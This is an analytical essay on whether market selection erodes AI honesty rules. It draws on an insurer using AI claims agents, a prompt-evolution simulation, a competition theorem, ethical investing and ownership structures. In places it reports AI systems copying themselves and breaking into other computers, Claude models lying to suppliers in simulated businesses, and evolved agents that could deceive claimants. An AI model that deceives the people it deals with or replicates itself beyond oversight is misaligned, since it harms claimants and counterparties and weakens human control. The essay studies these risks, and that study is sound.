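Boudry and Friederich point out that aviation and nuclear power became safer even though companies competed. Regulation, liability and passengers' fear of crashes all rewarded safety. These precedents are less reassuring about claims handling, because a claimant who settles for too little may never find out that the payment was too low, whereas plane crashes are widely reported.

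Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that a domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since people also breed fighting dogs. An insurer that keeps whichever claims agent saves it the most money is selecting for profit and may end up with a deceptive agent. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry compares harmful AI products to cigarettes that tobacco companies designed to be addictive, where the harm comes from what people wanted. This comparison counts against replacement logic because it attributes the decision to the owner, but an owner who chooses honesty still faces competition from rivals who don't.

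Boudry says that a truly Darwinian case would need "deceptive agents outcompeting honest ones over many generations of selection". The agents would have to inherit their deceptiveness, and it would have to help them survive. He thinks deception has so far hurt an AI's prospects, because developers retrain models that show it. Andon Labs' results are mixed. Claude models became more honest with Opus 4.8 and then less honest with the next release.

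In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They grant that evolution did not produce this behaviour, but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Good behaviour in tests would not reassure them, because testers see only what a system does and can miss rare, catastrophic failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also had to judge by what they could see.

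Müller and colleagues want regulators to act before the evidence is conclusive. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask for a measurable standard that regulators could use to determine when an AI system, together with the software around it, has become able to evolve.

Honesty rules could disappear if firms kept the most profitable instructions and dropped the others, even if no AI escaped or copied itself.

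### An experiment with evolving instructions

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of selection on groups of 20 AI agents that answer arithmetic problems for money. The agents all used the same model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936).

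Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, there was no fine, but agents paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote. An agent went bankrupt when its balance fell below zero. The model then wrote a prompt for the agent's replacement by varying the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors.

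Nobody told the agents how the market paid or whether their answers were right, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payment rule either, so neither it nor the agents could plan to exploit the rule.

Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral condition without payments or bankruptcies. Each round, they replaced two random agents with rewritten copies of other random agents. This condition shows how far, if at all, rewriting alone pushes prompts in a particular direction. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

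| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | Tokens per answer, first and last round | Agents replaced per round |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Fine for errors | 37%, 94% | 312, 443 | 0.74 |
| Charge for tokens | 37%, 10% | 309, 160 | 1.99 |
| Neutral | 38%, 67% | 310, 383 | 2 |

Accuracy rose to 67% in the neutral condition, which had no selection, though with only ten runs that rise could be due to chance. The fairest estimate of the fines' effect is therefore the difference between 94% and 67%. By the same comparison, the charge for tokens lowered accuracy by more than the fall from 37% to 10%, because accuracy might otherwise have risen. Both differences in accuracy from the neutral condition are statistically significant, but the greater number of tokens in the market with fines is not.

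Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nobody had put a price on it. The model solves these problems mainly by writing out the steps, which uses tokens. By the last rounds, prompts in that market contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder. No agent had pursued its own interest, which fits the title of a paper Pilgrim and colleagues cite, Ramsey and Tao's *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous* (2026).

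An insurer could lose its honesty in the same way. Suppose its software rewrites the prompts its AI uses to handle claims every week and keeps the versions that produce the shortest conversations. Telling a claimant about a benefit she has overlooked takes a few extra sentences, so the software may drop the instruction to do so. Nobody at the insurer would have decided to mislead anyone, only to let the software edit that instruction. The owner could prevent this by barring the software from editing the honesty rule and by testing each new version for honesty as well as cost.

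Boudry and Friederich would presumably still call this breeding, since people set the payment rules. Darwin called it unconscious selection when breeders changed their animals without meaning to, and an insurer that watches only its costs would be doing much the same.

The speed of the change is weak evidence about real firms. Pilgrim and colleagues built bankruptcy and the copying of winners into the market, and the first agents lost money fast. An agent that writes 309 tokens per answer loses 209 units a round, about twice its revenue, and goes bankrupt in the fifth round. If it lost only 2% of its revenue, its starting balance would last 500 rounds. The agents also could not set prices, and no customer left because of a wrong answer.

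Pilgrim and colleagues also intend bankruptcy in the experiment to cover cases where an owner tries different prompts and discontinues the ones that do badly. An insurer can do this without going out of business.

### When rivalry between AI providers helps users

Competition can also give users better AI than any provider wants to supply. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who faces several AI providers, none of which shares her aims. In one version of the model, each provider commits to how its AI will behave. The user evaluates all the AIs and then uses only the one that serves her best.

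They prove that in equilibrium, when no provider could gain by changing only its own AI, she does almost as well as she would with a perfectly aligned one. The proof needs some weighted average of the providers' aims to come close to hers:

|w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₖUₖ + c − u| ≤ ε

u is the value of an outcome to the user, each U is its value to one provider, and c is a constant. The weights w are nonnegative and add up to 1. ε is the largest error across all actions the user might take in all situations. If the condition holds, she loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned AI.

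Suppose a doctor always prescribes one of two drugs, and each drug's maker offers an AI to advise her. Each AI's aim is the patient's health plus a bonus of 0.2 if she prescribes its maker's drug. The average of their aims is the patient's health plus 0.1, whichever drug she prescribes, so the biases cancel and ε is zero.

Suppose both AIs give the doctor worse advice than an unbiased one would. Either maker could switch to unbiased advice and win her over. If neither wants to, each must like the results of the current advice at least as much as those of unbiased advice. The current advice must then serve the average of the two makers' aims at least as well as unbiased advice would. But that average matches the doctor's own aims, so the current advice cannot be worse for her after all.

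The assumption fails if the providers share a bias. If both makers also gained whenever the doctor prescribed a drug instead of rest, every weighted average would include that gain. Unrestrained insurers share such a bias, since they all profit when a claimant settles for less. One insurer that cared about claims exactly as the claimant does would be enough to satisfy the assumption, because it could be given all the weight.

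Even then, customers would have to evaluate claims handling before choosing an insurer, and few can. Providers in the model also still care what the user does after she picks another provider, whereas an insurer has little interest in the claims of a customer it has lost. The theorem seems to fit companies that sell AI advice to doctors better than it fits insurers.

Collina and colleagues tested their assumption by having a model rate 1,000 moral scenarios under 100 differently worded prompts. Measured against a target set of ratings, the best weighted average of these ratings had about 52% less error than the best single prompt. For film ratings, where the target was human viewers' average rating, the error was about 71% smaller. But the same AI model produced the target in the moral test, and neither test measured commercial interests, where a shared bias seems more likely.

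### What AI changes in the arithmetic

AI could affect the speed of selection among firms in several ways, and most of them are still conjecture.

| Change | Effect on elimination | Effect on adaptation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper entry | Faster | Faster, as owners' incomes fall | Conjecture, apart from one small trial |
| Growth that needs fewer managers | Faster if investors prefer unrestrained firms | Little direct effect | Conjecture |
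| Instant copying of instructions | Slower if firms copy before they fail | Much faster | Measured only in simulation |
| Thinner margins | Faster | Faster | Conjecture |
| Shared models | Less dependent on luck | Faster, as the cost of a rule becomes visible | Conjecture |

If AI made it cheaper to enter the insurance market, premiums would fall sooner, removing the economic profit that can pay for restraint. Andon Labs' real-world trial showed that trying to start a business with AI already costs little. But most of the businesses in the trial sold nothing, so such attempts do not yet create strong competition. A new insurer would also still need a lot of capital.

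Honest founders also benefit when starting a firm is cheap. If AI halved the lifespans of both groups in the earlier example based on Austrian firms, prejudiced employers would still make up 43% of the total, because new ones would keep opening.

Growth may depend less on managers with AI, because an insurer can run more copies of its AI agents instead of hiring and training claims staff. If this raised the restrained and unrestrained insurers' growth rates by the same amount, the rates would still differ by 2 percentage points, and the restrained insurer's relative size would still take 35 years to halve.

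The result changes if investors put their money only into the more profitable insurer. New capital equal to 5% of its existing capital each year reduced the halving time to 10 years in the earlier calculation. If AI allowed the insurer to put 20% a year to use, the difference in growth would be 22 points and the halving time would be

ln 2 ÷ 0.22 = 3.2 years

Only 2 of the 22 points come directly from the cost of honesty. The other 20 depend on how investors react to it, and customers would have to switch insurers just as quickly.

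Instant copying mainly affects adaptation. If one in ten restrained owners copied an unrestrained rival's instructions each year, the number of restrained insurers would halve in less than seven years, even if none failed. If AI also let owners compare results every quarter, and one in ten copied a rival each time, the number would halve in about 20 months. Honesty rules could spread just as quickly in a market where they raise profits. An owner who refuses to copy anyone keeps his own rule however fast the others change, though he may soon have more unrestrained rivals.

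Margins might not shrink, because an insurer that cuts its costs and its premium by the same amount earns as much per policy as before. If they do shrink, even a small drop can greatly shorten the time an insurer survives while following a costly rule. An insurer with capital equal to 20% of revenue and a rule that costs 2% of revenue a year can last 20 years if its unrestrained rivals have an accounting margin of 1%, but only 10 years if they have none.

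If competing firms used the same AI model, differences in luck and skill could obscure the cost of restraint less. Differences in skill obscured the effect of honesty on Vending-Bench, but two insurers using the same model would not differ in that way. If each insurer's yearly profit has a volatility of $16 million, as before, and their luck is independent, the difference between their profits has a volatility of about $22.6 million. The restrained insurer falls behind by an average of $2 million a year, so its total shortfall takes 128 years to equal one standard deviation of the accumulated difference in luck. If shared models halved the volatility of the difference, it would take 32 years.

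Firms with the same model can still behave very differently, as the agents did in Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment. If insurers come to differ mainly in what they tell their AI, an honesty rule could have more influence on which ones grow.

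## Whether owners, investors and customers will bear the cost

A less profitable firm can last as long as someone accepts a lower return or pays a higher price. For the restrained insurer, that means a return of 6% instead of 8%, or premiums about 2% higher. Investors and customers can also share the cost. Together they cover it if

p + x × K = c

where p is the price increase that customers accept, x is the return that investors give up, K is the firm's capital as a multiple of its yearly revenue (1 for the insurers), and c is the cost of restraint. If the insurer's investors accept 7.5%, its customers only have to pay 1.5% more.

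The retailer's capital is only a fifth of its revenue, so its investors would have to give up 10 percentage points of return, while its customers would still pay only 2% more. Investors who accept lower returns therefore help most in businesses that need a lot of capital.

### How ethical investors change the cost of capital

Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner (2001), in *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior*, modelled ethical investors who refuse to own shares in polluting companies. Other investors then have to hold more of those shares, which exposes them to more risk from the same few companies. They accept this only if the shares are cheap enough to offer a higher return. A low share price raises a polluter's cost of capital, because the company has to give up a larger part of itself for every dollar it raises. It will reform if this costs more than reforming would. Heinkel and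 colleagues estimated that ethical investors would need to control more than 20% of all funds before any polluter reformed, and at the time they controlled at most 10%.

Ethical investors can also have an effect without a boycott. *Sustainable Investing in Equilibrium* (Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor, 2019) models investors who enjoy owning companies they approve of. They pay more for those shares and accept a lower return, but they give up less than they would have been willing to.

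The outcome for the insurers depends on the gap between their costs of capital. Suppose investors find deceptive claims handling shameful and will fund the unrestrained insurer only if it earns 10%. Premiums must then settle at a level that gives it 10%. The restrained insurer earns 2 points less, which is exactly the 8% its own investors want.

The same three economists give a formula for this gap in a later review, Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024), in *Sustainable Investing*:

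gap = M × V × t × λ ÷ ((1 − λ) × b × (1 − b))

Here λ is the ethical investors' share of all wealth, t is how far they shift their portfolios towards companies they like, and b is the share of the market made up of companies they dislike. M is the extra return that shares offer over safe investments. V measures how differently the shares of liked and disliked companies move, relative to how much the whole market moves. If V is small, the two groups of shares are close substitutes, and other investors will hold the unpopular ones for very little extra return.

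In their example, M is 8%, V is 5%, t is 20 percentage points and b is 40%. The gap is then 1.8 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) if ethical investors own 5% of all wealth, 33 if they own half and 100 if they own three quarters. The gap would reach the insurer's 2 percentage points if they owned about 86%.

Even that is optimistic, because the example holds t fixed. As ethical investors become more numerous, prices reflect their preferences more, and only investors with stronger preferences would still shift their portfolios by 20 points. If preferences stayed as strong as in the 5% case, the gap would be about 35 basis points even if every investor shared them.

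### How large the effect is

In *The Impact of Impact Investing*, Berk and van Binsbergen (2025) estimate the effect of selling the shares of harmful companies at 0.44 basis points. They count less than 2% of American stock market wealth as socially conscious, and they find that the shares of "dirty" and "clean" companies move closely together. Using a trade group's much higher count of ethical money raises the estimate only to 8 basis points, according to *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, a Stanford Graduate School of Business interview about the study. Berk and van Binsbergen also found little effect on the share prices of companies that joined or left a large social index.

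Older evidence on alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies points to a much larger effect. Hong and Kacperczyk (2009), in *The price of sin*, found that between 1965 and 2006 these companies' shares returned 26 to 29 basis points a month more than comparable shares. Without tobacco, the difference was about 2.5% a year. The companies' valuations were 15% to 20% lower, which implies an extra return of about 2% a year. But Hong and Kacperczyk think part of this return compensates investors for the risk of lawsuits rather than for owning shares that others avoid.

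Past returns are a poor guide to what investors require, because a few surprising years can dominate them. If people become more worried about the climate, green companies' shares rise, even though investors who buy them afterwards should expect lower returns. In *In Search of the True Greenium*, Eskildsen, Ibert and colleagues (2025) instead estimate the return implied by current share prices and forecasts. They measure how green a company is by how much of it sustainable funds own. The greenest third of companies has a cost of equity 0.82 percentage points lower than the brownest third. For companies that also borrow, the effect on the total cost of capital is about half as large.

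*Climate capitalists*, by Gormsen, Huber and Oh, uses the figures that companies give investors for their own cost of capital. Green and brown companies reported about the same figure until 2016. Since then, the greener half has reported a cost of capital 1 percentage point lower, on average, than the other half. Gormsen and colleagues also put the estimates from 18 other papers on the same scale. Those estimates range in size from zero to almost ten times theirs, and some show a higher cost of capital for greener companies.

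The investors who gave up the most had deliberately chosen funds with a social purpose. Barber, Morse and Yasuda (2021) estimate in *Impact investing* that investors in such venture capital funds accepted expected returns 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points lower.

| Evidence | Gap in return, points a year | Share of the insurer's 2 points | Cost covered at the retailer, share of revenue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
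| Berk and van Binsbergen, divestment | 0.0044 | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| Eskildsen and colleagues, greenest and brownest thirds | 0.82 | 41% | 0.16% |
| Gormsen and colleagues, managers' own figures | 1.0 | 50% | 0.2% |
| Hong and Kacperczyk, without tobacco or from valuations | 2–2.5 | 100–125% | 0.4–0.5% |
| Barber and colleagues, impact funds | 2.5–3.7 | 125–185% | 0.5–0.7% |

The two most recent measurements suggest that ordinary investors might cover up to half of the insurer's cost if they cared about honest claims handling as much as they do about the environment and could recognize it equally well. The second condition seems harder to meet, because an AI's instructions are usually private, whereas anyone can see that a company makes cigarettes, and rating agencies score companies' emissions. In Eskildsen and colleagues' theory, a score's effect is 39 basis points per standard deviation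 times its correlation with what green investors as a whole reward. If a score for honest AI had a correlation of 0.1, its effect would be about 4 basis points per standard deviation.

Investors' motives are more encouraging for the restrained insurer. Pastor and colleagues describe an experiment by Heeb and others in which experienced investors paid more for sustainable investments, but no more for one that cut emissions ten times as much. Such investors want to own something they approve of, regardless of how much good it does. Replacement logic matters little to them, since they would prefer the honest insurer even if they were sure that another company would deceive the same claimants. However, an insurer with a well-publicized but trivial ethics policy might attract them just as easily.

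Most people are not in this group, though. In a survey of Vanguard's American customers that Pastor and colleagues cite, the average respondent expected ethical investments to earn 2.1% a year less than the market. Only 24% gave ethics as a reason to make such investments, and 48% saw no reason to make them.

A few committed investors may be enough, however, if they fund the insurer directly. At a required return of 8%, a company that earns $6 million a year is worth $75 million. If the restrained insurer's founders put in $100 million, the rule costs them $25 million as soon as the market learns of it. Anyone who later buys their shares for $75 million earns the normal 8%. But every new dollar the insurer raises to grow is worth only 75 cents to an ordinary investor, so it has to come from someone who cares about the rule.

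Berk and van Binsbergen recommend this kind of funding over divestment. Refusing a profitable project leaves it to other investors, but paying for a project that nobody else would fund changes what gets built. Here, replacement logic applied to investors favours those who fund restraint.

### Owners who will not sell

An insurer worth $75 million with its honesty rule and $100 million without it is an obvious takeover target, so the rule is safe only if whoever controls the company refuses to sell.

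Industrial foundations are one kind of owner that can refuse. Such a foundation has no owners and controls a company under a charter, usually written by the company's founder. The Carlsberg Foundation, which controls the Danish brewer, is a well-known example. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues write in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that these foundations are common in northern Europe and little known elsewhere.

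A foundation also has no living expenses, so it can be patient and reinvest more of its profit. In Blume and Easley's models, such patience can offset a lower return. Suppose the unrestrained insurer earns 8% but pays half its profit to shareholders, so it grows by 4% a year. A foundation whose restrained insurer earns 6% can reinvest all of it, grow by 6% a year and gain on its rival. It could give a third of its profit to charity and still match its rival's growth.

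Danish foundations seem to last. Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever* reports that they last five times longer than other types of companies. Thomsen and colleagues find that their ownership of companies is far more stable than other kinds of ownership. But founders are more likely to leave a foundation a thriving company than a failing one, so the foundations' longevity probably comes partly from starting with strong companies.

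*Foundation Ownership and Sustainability* (2025) compared listed foundation-owned companies with others of similar size in the same industries between 2003 and 2020. The foundation-owned companies had better environmental and social scores. They also kept up their efforts during the financial crisis, when, according to Copenhagen Business School's summary, other companies cut back.

The school adds that this conduct did not hurt financial performance. A review chapter, *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), likewise calls the model financially sustainable, as long as the foundations are well governed. These findings are limited good news for the restrained insurer. If the companies gave up no profit, their good conduct cost them little, so their experience does not show whether a foundation would keep paying for a rule that cost 2% of revenue every year.

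A non-profit that sets its prices at cost is more exposed to competition than a foundation that owns a profitable company, because the non-profit has no return to give up. This is why non-profits fared badly against for-profit rivals in Dewatripont and Tirole's model. A foundation-owned insurer can absorb the 2% out of its 8% return.

### Anthropic's founders have control but need cash

Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 under a structure that shields its management from those shareholders. It faces the same problem as the insurer over who pays for restraint, although Anthropic, as a seller of AI, limits what it will build and whom it will serve, while the insurer limits how it uses the AI it has bought.

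Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, describes Anthropic's share classes. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the vote on almost everything. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees, holds another single share and elects a majority of the board. Neither share gives its holder any claim on profits. The public can buy only ordinary shares, which together carry at most 49.9% of the vote, however many Anthropic issues.

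This structure is stronger than the earlier one. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could end the trust's control. Under the new structure, the founders' share lapses only when fewer than three of them have remained in the holding company for 90 days. A hostile buyer who acquired every ordinary share would still not control the company.

Anthropic's founders decide how much restraint to exercise, but other people pay for most of it. Each founder owns about 240 million shares, and Lichtenberg's figures imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company. If a principle costs Anthropic $1 billion, their shares lose about $100 million and everyone else's lose $900 million. Once the founders have given away 80% of their holdings, as they have pledged to do, their part of the loss falls to about $20 million. That makes it easy for them to keep an expensive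 principle, but it would also make it cheap for them to pursue a bad idea, since their voting rights don't depend on acting ethically.

Shielding control of a company does not give it the large amounts of cash it needs to develop AI. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May at a valuation of $965 billion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic leapfrogs OpenAI with a record $965 billion valuation*). According to Fortune, its filing includes plans to spend up to $567 billion on computing, almost nine times as much as it raised in May. The money must come from customers, lenders or new shareholders, none of whom is obliged to provide it.

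New shareholders who dislike a costly principle can pay less for their shares. If the $965 billion valuation includes the new money, the investors in May received about 6.7% of Anthropic for their $65 billion. If they had expected restraint to make the company worth a fifth less, they would have asked for about 8.4%. A company valued this highly can afford such a discount, but a small insurer that investors already doubt may find no buyers for its shares at any price.

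Investors do not seem to avoid companies just because their founders keep control. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's data on American technology companies that have gone public since 1980. Those with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. But founders with the most promising companies are the ones who can insist on keeping control, so the share structure may not have caused the higher returns.

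### What an insurer's customers might pay

If customers bear the whole cost, the restrained insurer has to charge $102 for a policy that costs $100 elsewhere. Because the extra $2 covers the cost of honest claims handling on each policy, the insurer does not have to keep all its customers. It could shrink to the people who value the rule and still earn a normal return.

Fixed costs limit how far the insurer can shrink. Suppose $10 million of its yearly costs stay the same whatever its size. With a million policies, that is $10 per policy. If half the customers leave, it becomes $20, and the premium has to rise from $102 to $112, which will drive away more customers.

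The best evidence on whether shoppers will pay more for ethical products comes from real shops, because people in surveys can say they would pay more without having to do it. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira (2015), in *Consumer Demand for the Fair Trade Label*, ran an experiment in 26 stores of an American grocery chain. Sales of two popular coffees rose by almost 10% when they carried a Fair Trade label instead of a neutral one. Raising the price of the more expensive coffee by 8% did not reduce its sales, but raising the price of the cheaper one by 9% cut its sales by 30%.

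If customers responded to price as buyers of the cheaper coffee did, a 2% increase would reduce sales by about 7%, somewhat less than the label raised them. The restrained insurer could tolerate that. But a shopper recognizes the label at a glance and trusts the organization behind it, while a policyholder may have only the insurer's own advertising to judge by.

An insurance customer has a better reason to pay extra than someone buying Fair Trade coffee. The extra money for the coffee is meant for farmers the shopper will never meet, whereas the $2 million that the honesty rule costs goes to the insurer's own claimants, so customers get their $2 back on average. Even an entirely selfish customer should accept the higher premium if she believes the insurer's promise, so the insurer mainly has to prove that it keeps it. An independent auditor could read the AI's instructions and check a sample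 of its letters, which would be easier than checking the habits of a thousand human claims handlers.

### What buyers of AI want

Companies that sell AI often sell it to other companies, which frequently pay for constraints on what the system does. A language model trained only to predict text may continue a customer's complaint instead of answering it. Developers made such models useful by training them to follow instructions, which ruled out most of what they could otherwise have written. Businesses often prefer a reliable system to a more versatile one. Some abilities also have no commercial value, such as the ability of an insurance claims agent to plan a thousand years ahead, so giving them up costs the seller nothing.

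*AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment* (Rinehart, 2026) argues that competition has pushed AI developers in this direction. The pressure to release new models gave them a reason to build better tools for finding faults. One such tool, Petri, puts a model through long, realistic scenarios designed to elicit deception or sabotage, and a second model scores its behavior. Developers can then try to improve the score as they would any other. Rinehart reports that models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google misbehaved much less in such tests during 2025, but he cautions that the trend may not continue as models become more capable.

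His evidence shows that models improved while their developers competed, but not that competition caused the improvement. He calls xAI "a different story altogether", although it faced the same rivals. Some Claude models released in 2026 also lied to suppliers in Andon Labs' simulated businesses.

An insurer can also misuse a well-behaved model. An AI that follows instructions reliably helps the restrained insurer enforce its honesty rule, but it also helps the unrestrained insurer, which can tell it to describe every first offer as final. Only a model that refuses such instructions would protect claimants, and the unrestrained insurer would consider that refusal a defect.

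Buyers can also punish a seller for limiting how its product is used. For example, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

Price may matter to more buyers than principle or politics. The news site The Record reported in November 2026 that the Republican chairs of two US House committees had criticized American companies for adopting Chinese AI models. The chairs objected on security grounds. The companies, which include Airbnb and DoorDash, chose the models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. Their choices show that large American firms will change suppliers to save money, but not that these companies wanted a less ethical AI.

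Buyers can download these models and retrain them, so an insurer whose AI supplier forbids deception could switch to a model it controls. The supplier's ban then protects claimants only as long as its model's advantage in quality or price is worth more to the insurer than what it expects to gain from misleading them.
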